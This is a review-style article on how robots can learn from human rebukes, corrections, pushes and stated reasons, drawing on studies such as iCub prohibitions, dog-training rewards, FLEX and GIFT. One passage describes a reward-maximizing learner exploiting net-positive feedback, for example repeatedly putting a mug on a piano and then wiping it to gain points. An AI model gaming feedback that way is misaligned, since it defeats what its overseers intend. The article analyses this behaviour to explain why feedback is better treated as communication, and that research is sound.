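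Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study late interventions in systems where a person watches a machine and takes over when it goes wrong. In their example, a vehicle veers off its path and the person takes over just before it hits a tree. The vehicle learns to avoid trees but may not learn to avoid veering.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the person keeps a running total of how bad recent behaviour has been and steps in when the total passes a threshold. Suppose each second of tilt adds one point. An attentive host with a threshold of 2 speaks after three seconds, and a distracted host with a threshold of 6 speaks after seven. The robot can't observe the threshold, so the person reports roughly how late each rebuke was, either straight away or after all the data have been collected.

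The learner can then compare stretches of behaviour. A stretch that provoked a takeover at some threshold must have been worse than any stretch that passed without one at the same or a lower threshold. From many such pairs, the learner estimates how bad each action is, so it can find the bad actions in a long window without blaming the harmless ones. It also trains on slightly corrupted versions of the person's own actions to keep its estimates realistic. In simulated driving and humanoid tasks, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

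The method depends on people being able to say how late they reacted. At home, "How long had that been bothering you?" is an easy enough question, though the answer will be rough. When a human supervised the machine in these experiments, the delays were unplanned. Sometimes the person missed the moment, and sometimes they waited to see whether the machine would recover.

Two 2026 papers examine whether a robot can learn from when a person steps in, without having to ask. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the same shapes-and-holes task as the 2025 study of competent and incompetent robots, with data from 120 people, 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections. A model trained on these data used seven features of the arm's movement, such as whether it was heading straight for the hole, to predict whether and when a correction would come. It did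 better than a model given only the efficiency of the path. It also did better when the distance to the hole was left out, so people may care more about how the arm is moving than how far it has to go.

They then used the model in reverse, calculating for each point on a grid over the board how likely a person would be to step in at exactly that moment if that point were the right destination. Combining this timing evidence with where the person took hold and which way they first pushed gave a better estimate of the destination than either kind of evidence alone. This was true only when they excluded corrections from the last tenth of the path; with those included, the timing made the estimate worse. The timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the hole.

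Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from the same experiment and analyzed what happened before and after each correction separately. They assumed that each moment before a correction was slightly worse than the one before it, until the person stepped in. They also assumed that the corrected movement was better, point by point, than the one the robot had planned. They trained one model on each set of comparisons and a third that combined them.

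The run-up was better than the aftermath for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds against 1.18 in the tuning runs. The aftermath was more accurate for predicting where the shape should go. The combined model did best at this, but it was not significantly better than the run-up alone. This is encouraging for a robot that hears only "no", since a rebuke provides a run-up but no corrected movement. The models also worked about as well on people they had not trained on.

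Wang and Fitzgerald also tried assuming that the robot did well up to some peak and then went wrong, which performed worse than assuming a steady decline. Their robot arm drifted towards the wrong hole, so its behavior got worse gradually. A robot at the dinner table grasps, lifts and turns as separate actions, and any of them could be the first mistake, so the peak assumption might not perform worse there. Neither paper tested whether a robot that uses this information later needs fewer corrections.

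### Saying "no" before the act

The host may have spoken because the robot was about to pour the wine away, in which case the act she objected to never happened. Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) recorded many objections of this kind in *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*. They asked ten people to teach the names of shapes to iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, over five sessions of about five minutes each. The teachers were to imagine that the robot was two years old. In the first three sessions, coloured dots marked two or three of the five boxes on the table as forbidden. The researchers told the teachers to stop the robot touching those boxes and showed them how to push its arm back.

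The experiment tested a theory that children learn "no" from their parents' prohibitions because they hear the word while frustrated. The robot frowned when anyone pushed its arm, and it attached its current mood to the most prominent word in what the person was saying. If people said "no" as they pushed, the robot would link the word with frustration.

Only 18% of prohibitions came while the person was holding the arm back. In 12% of cases the person spoke first and pushed afterwards, and in 46% they didn't push at all, often moving the box out of reach instead. One participant contributed 61 of the 143 cases without a push, and leaving that person out lowers the 46% to about a third. Another participant pushed every time they objected.

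As a result, the robot often learned "no" while it was reaching for a box it liked. Judges found 30% of its negative remarks in the last two sessions appropriate, compared with about two thirds in a similar experiment that had no forbidden boxes. Agreement between the judges was borderline, but the gap is large.

A robot interpreting a rebuke can't rely on a push to mark the moment of the offence, and it can't look only at what it has already done. When a host says "No, you can't touch that" to a reaching robot, the robot has done nothing worse in the last half-second than move its arm. It should therefore include its own next planned step among the actions the rebuke might be about. It should give that step more weight when its movement made the plan obvious, because the host can't object to a plan they couldn't guess. Turning towards the sink with a glass in hand is a fairly clear sign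 of what the robot plans to do, so the turn may matter even if it came too late to have prompted the rebuke.

Förster and colleagues also distinguished prohibitions, which were meant to stop something the robot was doing, from disallowances, which expressed a more general rule, such as "You can't have this one" said while showing the robot a box. They counted 200 prohibitions and 65 disallowances, so even with a forbidden object in front of them, people mostly talked about the act in progress. One example, "No you're not holding it, but you can look at them", forbids holding but allows looking.

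### A comment or a penalty

All of this assumes that a rebuke is a comment on something the robot did. Much of machine learning would instead treat it as a penalty. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, and a rebuke is a negative reward. The two readings give the same result for a single action but can give very different results over a sequence of actions.

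Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, built a task to show the difference. People trained a cartoon dog to walk along a path to a house without going through the garden. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider ranging from a mild shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to treats. In the first experiment, 39 people judged single steps by 24 different dogs. The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step lap that went up the path and back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, averaging +1.20 on a scale where one step could earn at most +1.

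A dog that wanted as much reward as possible would therefore stay outside, getting scolded in the garden and then praised on the path, over and over. The household robot could do the same. If it loses 1 point for putting a wet mug on the piano, gains 0.5 for picking the mug up and gains 1 for wiping the varnish, it comes out half a point ahead each time it does all three.

Most people (92%) said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, which suggests they didn't think dogs too short-sighted to run laps for praise. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog's progress was scripted, and on the last day it walked the lap. By then people had begun to cut back on praise for correct steps, but 24 of the 37 still gave a net reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication,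 not reinforcements*, reached the same conclusion across three sets of experiments, that people have a strong tendency to use reward and punishment to signal what they want.

A learner that treats rebukes as penalties will also return to its old behavior when the rebukes stop. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences, and who keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. Someone who wrote that way only for the praise would gradually stop. Similarly, if the robot treats a rebuke only as a penalty, it has no reason to keep mugs off the piano once the host has left the room. TAMER avoids both problems in principle, because its agent takes the action it expects the trainer to approve of most now, without adding up future approval, and it doesn't change what it has learned when the trainer is silent.

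A learner who reads feedback as a message must still work out what the message is about. In the first dog experiment, 17 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 responded to the kind of place the dog was in, praising it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Most of this second group had mentioned getting to the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had probably understood it. Only one of the 39 participants gave feedback that would have suited a reward-maximizing dog.

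If the host is like the second group, they are objecting to the robot holding the glass, so it matters little whether the robot attributes the "no" to the grasp or the lift. The robot should put the glass back. If the host were objecting to the speed of the lift, the robot wouldn't need to put it back.

### "No, gently"

A few extra words can settle much of this. If the host says "no, gently", the robot can assume that lifting the glass is all right and only the manner was wrong. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, worked out how a machine could learn from such remarks even if it doesn't yet know what "gently" means. Their motivating example is wiping a table, where marker pen needs quick, firm strokes but almonds need slow, gentle ones so they don't scatter.

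One approach starts from the idea that a correction has to make sense as a reply to what just happened, and has to deny some part of it. From "no, gently", the learner can infer that its last action wasn't gentle and that something unstated about the present situation calls for gentleness. In the experiments, the learner saw a coloured shape and chose a speed, an energy and a direction for an abstract action. If it acted on a red square and heard "no, do it quickly", the rule could be to act quickly on red squares, on anything red, or on any square.

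The learner keeps two counts for each rule, one for evidence in favour and one for evidence against, and its confidence in the rule is the first count divided by their sum. If both counts start at one, all three rules have a confidence of 2/3 after the correction. If the learner then acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", its confidence in the rule about red things falls to 2/4, and the other two stay at 2/3. A stricter learner would reject the rule about red things altogether. Counting lets the learner keep the rule, which matters because it is still working out which colours count as red. It also gives less weight to evidence when it is unsure of the colour.

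The learner learns the adverbs in a similar way. It is built to treat "gently" as a limit on energy, but it has to learn how much energy is too much. After each "no, gently", it labels the energy it just used as too high or otherwise wrong. After a "yes", it labels the energy as acceptable if it assigns a probability above 70% that a rule requiring gentleness applied.

Appelgren and Lascarides compared this learner with four others, each facing 100 situations in five separate trials. In one experiment the simulated teacher always stated the whole rule, as in "no, when you see red squares do it gently". In the other, the teacher stated half the rules only partially. The average number of mistakes was as follows:

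| Learner | Whole rules | Half partial |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from everything the teacher says | 5 | 11 |
| Ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Ignores what "no, gently" rules out | 10 | 22 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |

The two experiments used different rules, so the columns aren't directly comparable. In each, learners made a third to a half fewer mistakes when the teacher added words to "yes" or "no". This probably overstates the benefit of the added words, because the learner that heard only "yes" and "no" was also simpler and didn't recognise that two slightly different reds were the same colour. The teacher also never missed a mistake and never said anything false. If a host called out "gently!" but actually wanted the robot to leave the glass alone, this learner would learn to take people's drinks gently.

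## Finding the property of the object or scene that was at fault

From "No, gently", a robot can at least learn that it got the manner wrong. When the problem is an object or a place, people often leave out the word that would identify it. A robot that puts a glass of water near a laptop at the table's edge may know that the person minded, but not whether the problem was the laptop, the edge, the glass or the water. But people also give other clues when they object. They name things, stress a word, point, push the robot's arm, move something out of the way or say why they mind.

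### Wording, stress and pointing

Even a rebuke that names the relevant properties can leave doubt about which of them the rule restricts. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built a simulated task in which a learner has to stack ten coloured blocks in a single tower. The teacher has rules about colours that the learner doesn't know, and objects when the learner breaks one. A typical objection is "No, put red blocks on blue blocks", which has two readings:

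- the red-block rule: every red block must sit on a blue one, but a blue block can have any colour on top of it
- the blue-block rule: every blue block must have a red one on top of it, but a red block can sit on any colour

If there are more blue blocks than red ones, the learner can build a tower that obeys the red-block rule but not one that obeys the blue-block rule.

In speech, stress would show which rule the speaker meant. "Put RED blocks on blue blocks" expresses the red-block rule, and "put red blocks on BLUE blocks" the blue-block rule. Similarly, the rebuke "don't put the GLASS there" suggests that something else could go there, while "don't put the glass THERE" suggests that the glass could go somewhere else. In 2019 no speech recognition system could reliably detect stress, so Appelgren and Lascarides gave their learner the words as text.

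Speech models can now use stress, though not as well as people. For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) recorded an actor saying the same sentences with the stress on different words, and asked listeners to choose between two meanings. People chose correctly 92.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of that year's leading models, scored 77.5%, and most other models working directly from the audio did little better than guessing. Much of the difficulty was in hearing the stress. GPT-4o reached 86.2% when given a transcript with the stressed words marked, and a model that Yosha and colleagues trained on about 17,000 synthetic recordings reached the same score from the sound alone. A household robot could therefore treat stress as evidence if it allows for mishearing.

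Appelgren and Lascarides had their learner use the teacher's pointing instead. The teacher objects as soon as the learner can no longer finish the tower without breaking a rule. This happens when the block just placed breaks a rule, or when it takes the only place where a block still on the table could go. The teacher says the same sentence in both cases, but points at the tower in the first and at the block left on the table in the second.

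Suppose the learner puts a green block on a blue one and hears "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." The teacher could mean that every red block must sit on a blue block, or that every blue block must have a red block on it. If the teacher points at the tower, the tower itself must break the rule. The first rule doesn't apply to a tower with no red block, so the teacher must mean the second. If the teacher points at a red block on the table, the complaint is that no blue block is left for it to sit on, so the teacher must mean the first.

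A correction such as "no, gently" has to deny some part of what it corrects, so the teacher can't have meant a rule that the learner didn't break. If a robot puts a glass in the middle of a table and is told "Not there", for example, it can rule out "keep drinks away from the edge".

The learner doesn't know the colours in advance, so it has to apply the principle with probabilities. Say the teacher points at the tower, and the learner is 90% sure that the top block is red and 20% sure that the one under it is blue. The red-block rule explains the objection only if the top block is red and the lower one isn't blue. The blue-block rule explains it only if the top block isn't red and the lower one is blue. The two probabilities are:

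red-block rule: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

blue-block rule: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

After dividing each probability by the total, the learner is 97% sure that the teacher meant the red-block rule. It is also 97% sure that the top block is red, which helps it interpret the next correction. If it had known nothing about the colours and started at 50% for each block, both probabilities would have been 0.25 and the correction would not have favoured either rule. The learner has to work out the vocabulary and the rules together, and it learns least from the earliest corrections.

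Appelgren and Lascarides tested the learner on four planning problems with 50 scenarios each. One problem had one rule, one had two rules, and two had three rules. They compared it with a learner that used only the word "no" and the pointing, and with one that carried nothing over from one scenario to the next. The learner that used the whole sentence made the fewest mistakes on all four problems.

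In the single-rule problem, the learner that heard the teacher's whole sentence ended up with the one correct rule. The learner that heard only "no" eventually stopped making mistakes, but it ended up with 25 rules. When the teacher said "no" and pointed at the tower, it could conclude only that blocks of roughly one shade mustn't go on blocks of roughly another. So it collected prohibitions one pair of shades at a time, using its own categories. A household robot that hears only "no" could similarly end up with separate rules for the blue glass by the laptop, the tall glass by the laptop and the cup by the tablet. It might rarely make a mistake but still not know what to do with a vase.

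Words helped most when the same word kept coming up. In one of the three-rule problems, every rule involved red, so a learner that had worked out what "red" meant could apply it to all three. In the other problem, the rules had no colours in common, and the learner's advantage over the one that heard only "no" was much smaller.

The teacher here was another program that made no mistakes, and it always pointed in the way the learner expected. A person who waves a hand towards the table while saying "not that" gives weaker evidence, so a robot would have to treat the direction of the hand as uncertain, as the learner treats colour.

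A robot may be corrected even when its rules already include the relevant property. In their later work on manner, Appelgren and Lascarides list three mistakes that could lie behind "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". The learner may not have recognized the almonds, may not have known the rule, or may have wrongly judged its wiping to be gentle. Only the second mistake calls for a new rule. If a robot already keeps drinks away from electronics but puts a glass next to a closed laptop because it mistook the laptop for a book, it should get better at recognizing laptops, and adding a rule against putting glasses next to books would be wrong.

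### What one push changes

Some people object by pushing the robot's arm. Unlike a bare "no", a push shows roughly what the person would prefer, but it also changes many features at once. Someone who pushes the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes the angle of whatever it is holding.

The robots in this line of research score each possible path by multiplying every feature by a weight, which stands for how much the person cares about that feature, and adding up the results. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the bent path as the one the person wanted. It then compares the two paths and adjusts the weights:

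new weight = old weight + step size × (feature on the bent path − feature on the planned path)

Say the robot is carrying a cup too high above a table. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tips the cup slightly. Closeness to the table rises by 0.30 and the cup's uprightness falls by 0.12. With a step size of 1, the robot adds 0.30 to its weight for closeness and subtracts 0.12 from its weight for uprightness. It now carries the cup lower, as the person wanted, but takes less care not to spill it.

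In 2018 Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two colleagues proposed changing only one feature's weight at a time. They reasoned that real users' corrections don't isolate exactly what the robot did wrong (abstract reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, 2018). Their method treats each push as being about a single feature and updates the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the robot would raise the weight for closeness by 0.30 and leave the weight for uprightness unchanged.

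Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, explain why the feature that changed most is a sensible guess. If a person wanted to change one weight and could push perfectly, the push would alter the path just as changing that weight would. Real pushes are imperfect, so the robot looks for the weight whose change would best match the effect of the push. This is too slow to calculate while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mostly affects its own feature. The best match is then the weight whose feature changed most. This works only if the features are on comparable scales.

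A simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body while trying to lower it had to correct the one-feature robot for an average of 3.56 time steps, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated every weight. When the simulated person pushed accurately, the two robots behaved identically.

The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants taught a robot arm to carry a cup under each update rule. When the height and the cup's angle both started out wrong, the one-feature robot learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at preserving the correct angle but worse at learning the correct height. It may have learned height less well because, when a push tips the cup more than it lowers the arm, the one-feature robot updates the wrong weight and learns nothing about height, while the other robot learns a little about both. Participants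 rated the one-feature robot as less likely to learn things they hadn't meant to teach, but they didn't spend significantly less time or force correcting it. Eleven of the twelve had technical backgrounds and all had been told how each robot learned, so they may have pushed more precisely than most people would.

A weight learned this way also applies broadly. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next. A single push therefore sets a rule for tables in general, although nobody has mentioned the second table.

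A later paper, *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), treats several pushes as connected. If someone lowers the robot's arm and then levels the cup, the robot can infer from both pushes that they want the cup low and level. A robot that learns from each push separately might first learn to tip the cup and then have to unlearn it.

### When no known feature explains the push

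Updating one feature at a time doesn't help if the person cares about a feature the robot doesn't have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot's arm because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people. It has one for distance from the table, and her push happens to lower the arm, so it concludes that she wants things carried closer to the table. A robot that updated only the feature her push changed most would make the same error.

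The same problem arises in any calculation that divides probability among a fixed list of candidate rules. The posteriors always add up to 1, so one rule may still get a high probability even if every rule on the list is wrong. Bobu and colleagues note that even methods that track uncertainty about which rule is correct don't allow for the possibility that none of them is.

Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way of bringing about the change the robot noticed. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it down. She pushed mostly sideways, so lowering the arm was probably a side effect. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares the effort:

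efficiency = k ÷ (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push))

Here k is the number of joints, 7 for the arm in their experiments, and effort is the sum of the squared forces on the joints. Suppose the actual push had an effort of 10. If it was almost straight down, the smallest push that would have lowered the arm as much might have an effort of 9.5, which gives an efficiency of 7 ÷ 1, or 7. If it was mostly sideways, the smallest push might have an effort of only 3, which gives an efficiency of 7 ÷ 14, or 0.5.

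To find out which scores are high, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm to change a particular feature. They then calculated the scores the robot would have given with and without that feature in its model, and the scores were significantly higher with it. The robot uses these data to turn each new score into a probability that the push was about a feature in its model, and scales its learning accordingly. It learns as usual from a push when this probability is high, and almost nothing when it is very low.

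They then had 12 people teach the robot with and without this method. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, its behaviour stayed significantly closer to what they wanted with the method. When it did have the feature, there was no detectable difference, so the caution seems to have done little harm. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), again found that pushes that none of the robot's features account for still noticeably change what it learns about the features it has, so a robot that learns from every push picks up a good deal that nobody meant to teach it.

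A robot can take the same precaution by reserving some probability for a cause it hasn't considered. If it hears "Not there" and the glass was nowhere near a laptop or an edge, that should become the most probable explanation. This keeps the robot from learning to avoid the wrong thing, though it still won't know what to avoid.

### Moving the object instead of the robot

A robot that learns less from a push that its existing features don't explain still lacks the missing feature, so later work let people teach it. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (2021), the person drags the arm several times from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot builds a new feature whose value falls along each of these paths.

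The traces still move the arm relative to everything in the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead propose that the robot repeat the same movement while the person moves objects in a virtual copy of the scene until the movement is acceptable. Because the arm's path has not changed, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

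People's own corrections can help show which property was at fault. Suppose a robot puts a glass near both a laptop and the edge of a table, and someone says "Not there." If they then slide the laptop away and leave the glass where it is, the edge can't have been the problem. If they slide the glass along the edge, away from the laptop, the edge probably wasn't the problem either. If they move the glass to the middle of the table, the robot can't tell which was at fault, because the glass is now further from both.

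Ngui and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup next to it. When the person corrected the robot's arm, every learning method learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had been, rather than the laptop itself. When the person moved the laptop instead, one method learned a rule close to the correct one. It described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop to the left had the same effect as moving the hand to the right. Two other methods, which learned the relations between objects on their own, avoided far too wide an area.

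In another test, the robot had to learn to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. It got examples of what to avoid with the open cup, and an equal number with the closed cup that showed no preference. The two methods that had drawn too wide an area did best on the closed cup, with almost no error, ahead of the method that had located the laptop most precisely.

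Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves and haven't yet tested the idea with other people, who may not choose the most informative object to move. Moving the laptop shows that the laptop matters, but not whether the person would mind a glass beside a phone, a book or a cat. The researchers also wrote the robot's list of object properties, such as open, fragile or hot, by hand, and the robot couldn't have learned a rule about a property that wasn't on it.

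Another option is to ask the person. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look at several demonstrations of a task by the same person. A feature that the person cares about and attends to varies little between demonstrations. Someone carrying coffee might keep the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres. They may not care how close they get to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it, and the robot can't tell which from the movements alone.

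The robot first uses a language model to narrow the features down to those that plausibly matter for the task. It then compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it normally varies when people attend to it and when they don't. Next, it says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations. In a study with a real arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot. After a single rebuke there is no variation to measure, but the robot could still ask about its two most likely explanations. A question like "Is it the laptop or the edge?" takes a second to answer, but asking after every rebuke would soon annoy people.

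### Inferring the reason with a language model

People giving spoken corrections often mention an object without saying which of its properties matters. Most people told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" would also keep the coffee away from a phone, because they know that liquids can damage electronics. Recent systems use language models to supply this kind of common knowledge.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to revise the list of features that a robot's rules can refer to. Suppose the robot's list contains only its distance from a wooden bowl when it hears "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes three kinds of change, in this order:

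1. Add. The language model judges whether the existing features cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes distance to the laptop and writes the code to calculate it.
2. Generalize. The model writes a sentence or two on the purpose of the correction, such as protecting devices from liquid. It then goes through the features and widens any that fit this purpose, so distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronics.
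3. Mask. The model goes through the list again and drops whatever the task doesn't need, which here means the bowl.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each remaining feature. This division makes sense because people can easily say which things matter and use a movement to show how far away to stay. But it also means that FLEX doesn't use what people say about degree. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", it looks for a missing feature and ignores "even further".

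The researchers tested FLEX in simulated grid worlds. In one, a robot crosses a kitchen with a stove, a kettle and a fridge, and is told "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Each of the seven scenarios required a different combination of changes to the feature list. They compared FLEX with three alternatives. One only adds features, another starts with a long list and only removes features, and the third asks a language model for a complete new list in a single request. A score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst.

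| Changes needed | Only adds | Only removes | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The scenario in which the robot only had to generalize best shows how the methods handle the scope of a rebuke. The robot already had a feature for the stove and had to extend it to other hot things. FLEX scored 0.91, its lowest result, and the method that only adds features scored 0.59. That method could not broaden "stove" to "heat source", however clear the correction was.

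These scores are weaker evidence that FLEX widens a rule only when it should. In two of the kitchen scenarios, the robot hears the same sentence and starts with the same features: its distance from the goal, the stove and the fridge. Both scenarios require dropping the fridge, but one also requires widening the stove rule to all heat sources, while the other requires leaving it as it is. FLEX scored 1.00 in both. The sentence and the features can't explain why the correct answers differ, so presumably the scenes differed. If a kitchen contains no other heat source, a rule about stoves and a rule about heat sources lead to the same path, so widening the rule does no harm. A real person who minds only the stove would notice the wider rule once a kettle appeared.

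The same difficulty arises in a longer test, in which a simulated arm carries coffee across a table and receives a series of five corrections. By the fourth, the robot has learned to avoid the laptop, and so also avoids a phone lying in the same place. The user says "Good, don't spill on my laptop." When the laptop is removed, the robot carries the coffee over the phone, and the user has to say "Don't spill on my phone too" before the robot is expected to widen its rule to all electronics. In the researchers' opening example, however, FLEX widens the rule after a single sentence about a laptop. Two devices are better evidence for a rule about electronics than one, but whether one is enough is a matter of judgement.

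In the tests on the simulated arm, FLEX usually learned what the user wanted after one or two corrections and kept performing well as more came in. The comparison methods got worse because they accumulated irrelevant features or never revised the ones they had. Early in the sequence of corrections, the user says "Go near the bowl", wrongly thinking that the bowl matters, and later says "Wait, ignore the bowl now." A robot that can only add features has no good way to undo the first correction.

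Twelve people then compared FLEX with the method that only adds features and the method that only removes them. They watched simulated movements and typed five corrections for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods on understanding what they meant, and significantly higher than the adding method on performing the task and avoiding unintended changes. They also rated it highest for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences weren't significant.

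The researchers told the participants which preferences to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model could easily guess these preferences because nearly everyone shares them. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Suppose someone says "Don't put that by my laptop" because they want a clear space for their mouse. FLEX would probably infer that they were worried about spills. It would then needlessly keep water away from their phone, and might put a stapler where their mouse goes. Newer models are surely better at guessing common intentions than GPT-4o, which these experiments used, but no model can recover an unusual reason from a sentence that gives no sign of one. Whether a robot should widen a rule by default also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

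### Reasons that people give

The person may say which property was at fault. Suppose the robot puts a wet mug on the piano and hears "Don't, it's wet." The rule then extends to a wet glass or a dripping umbrella, but presumably not to a dry mug. If the person had said only "don't do that", the robot might have kept all mugs off the piano but put a dripping umbrella there.

Bayes' rule shows how adding "it's wet" to a rebuke about a wet mug on a piano can change which rule a robot infers. Suppose that before the rebuke the robot gives a probability of 0.5 to "no mugs on the piano", 0.3 to "nothing on the piano" and 0.2 to "nothing wet on the piano". Someone who wanted no mugs there, or nothing at all, would be unlikely to mention the wetness, so the chance of hearing "it's wet" might be 2% under either of those rules and 60% under the rule about wet things. After the rebuke, the probability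 of "nothing wet" rises to 0.88, while "no mugs" falls to 0.07 and "nothing" to 0.04. Repeating "don't do that" over the same wet mug would have left the probabilities unchanged.

A purpose changes which objects count as similar. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush. If the purpose is to pack art supplies, modelling clay and a sketchbook belong with the paintbrush. If the purpose is to set aside painting supplies, watercolours and an easel belong with it instead. A system that judges similarity by appearance might pack a dish scrubber, and one that judges it by name might pack a toothbrush.

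They also consider someone who always keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot might learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". It would then detour needlessly around the laptop when carrying a book, and could carry coffee over a phone. Knowing the person's purpose corrects both errors.

The GIFT system infers the purpose because nobody states it. A language model compares movements that the person prefers with movements that they don't, and writes a short description of what the person seems to want. When a new object appears, the model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that purpose. If the object is relevant, the robot treats it like the object it was trained on, so it handles the clay as it would the paintbrush. Otherwise, the robot ignores it. The robot doesn't have to relearn its weights. In four simulated tasks with more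 than 50 new objects, GIFT consistently did better than systems that matched objects by appearance or by name.

A robot could use the same procedure with a stated reason, and would have one less thing to guess. It would still have to decide how general the reason is. "It's wet" could mean that the person wants no water on the piano, or that they want nothing there that could damage the varnish. A hot, dry pan is acceptable under the first reading but not the second. Amin and colleagues prompt their language model for the broader purpose, so that it writes about liquids and electronics instead of coffee and a laptop. This prompt favours general descriptions but doesn't specify how general they should be, so the same rebuke might lead a robot to keep hot pans off the piano on one occasion and not on another. Once a robot has settled on a description, it should probably keep it until somebody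 objects, so that people can at least predict what it will do.

Some reasons aren't properties of the object. In "Don't, that's Casey's!", the reason is who owns it, and the robot can't tell who must follow the rule by looking more closely at the object.

Even a reason as plain as "it's wet" leaves the robot to work out what "it" is. If the owner varnished the piano that morning, they mean the piano, and putting a dry mug on the piano would be just as bad.

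## Finding the situations in which the rule holds

An owner who says "Don't, it's wet" to someone putting a mug on a newly varnished piano may be happy to have mugs there again once the varnish dries, but doesn't say so. People seldom mention the circumstances behind a rebuke because they are in those circumstances when they speak. A librarian who says "Please don't talk" has no reason to add "in here", but might be happy to talk at the bus stop.

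*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as applying to an action in a context. The context includes the place, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role. A rebuke gives the robot some idea of the action, but the robot has to infer the context from whatever was going on at the time.

Context seems to matter less for prohibitions than for instructions to do something. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. Some typed what one is "supposed to do here", and others what one is "not allowed to do here". The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 came up for only one scene, compared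 with 37 of the 80 things they weren't allowed to do. On average, a prohibition from one scene had roughly a 15% chance of being in the top ten for any particular other scene, while the chance for an instruction to do something was under 2%.

A rebuke conveys a prohibition, so a robot should expect it to apply in more places than an instruction would. But nearly half of the common prohibitions applied in only one scene, and the robot can't tell from the words "don't do that" whether the prohibition is one of these.

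### Writing the setting into the rule

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, proposed a way for a robot to store such rules. Each one has a setting, an action, a label (obligatory, forbidden or permitted) and a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One of their library rules, put into words, is:

in the library, yelling is forbidden [0.9, 1]

The middle of the interval, 0.95, is how sure the robot is that the label applies. The interval gets narrower as the robot gathers more evidence. The rule against talking in the library has the interval [0.3, 0.6], which might suit a robot that has seen a sign forbidding talking and also a group of people chatting at the checkout desk.

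Roughly, each new observation moves both ends of the interval towards 1 if it supports the rule and towards 0 if it counts against it. Suppose a robot knows nothing about a rule, so it starts at [0, 1], and gives each observation a weight of 0.2. One rebuke changes the interval to [0.2, 1], meaning that the robot has some evidence for the rule and none against it. If the robot then sees someone do the same thing and nobody minds, the interval becomes [0.16, 0.8].

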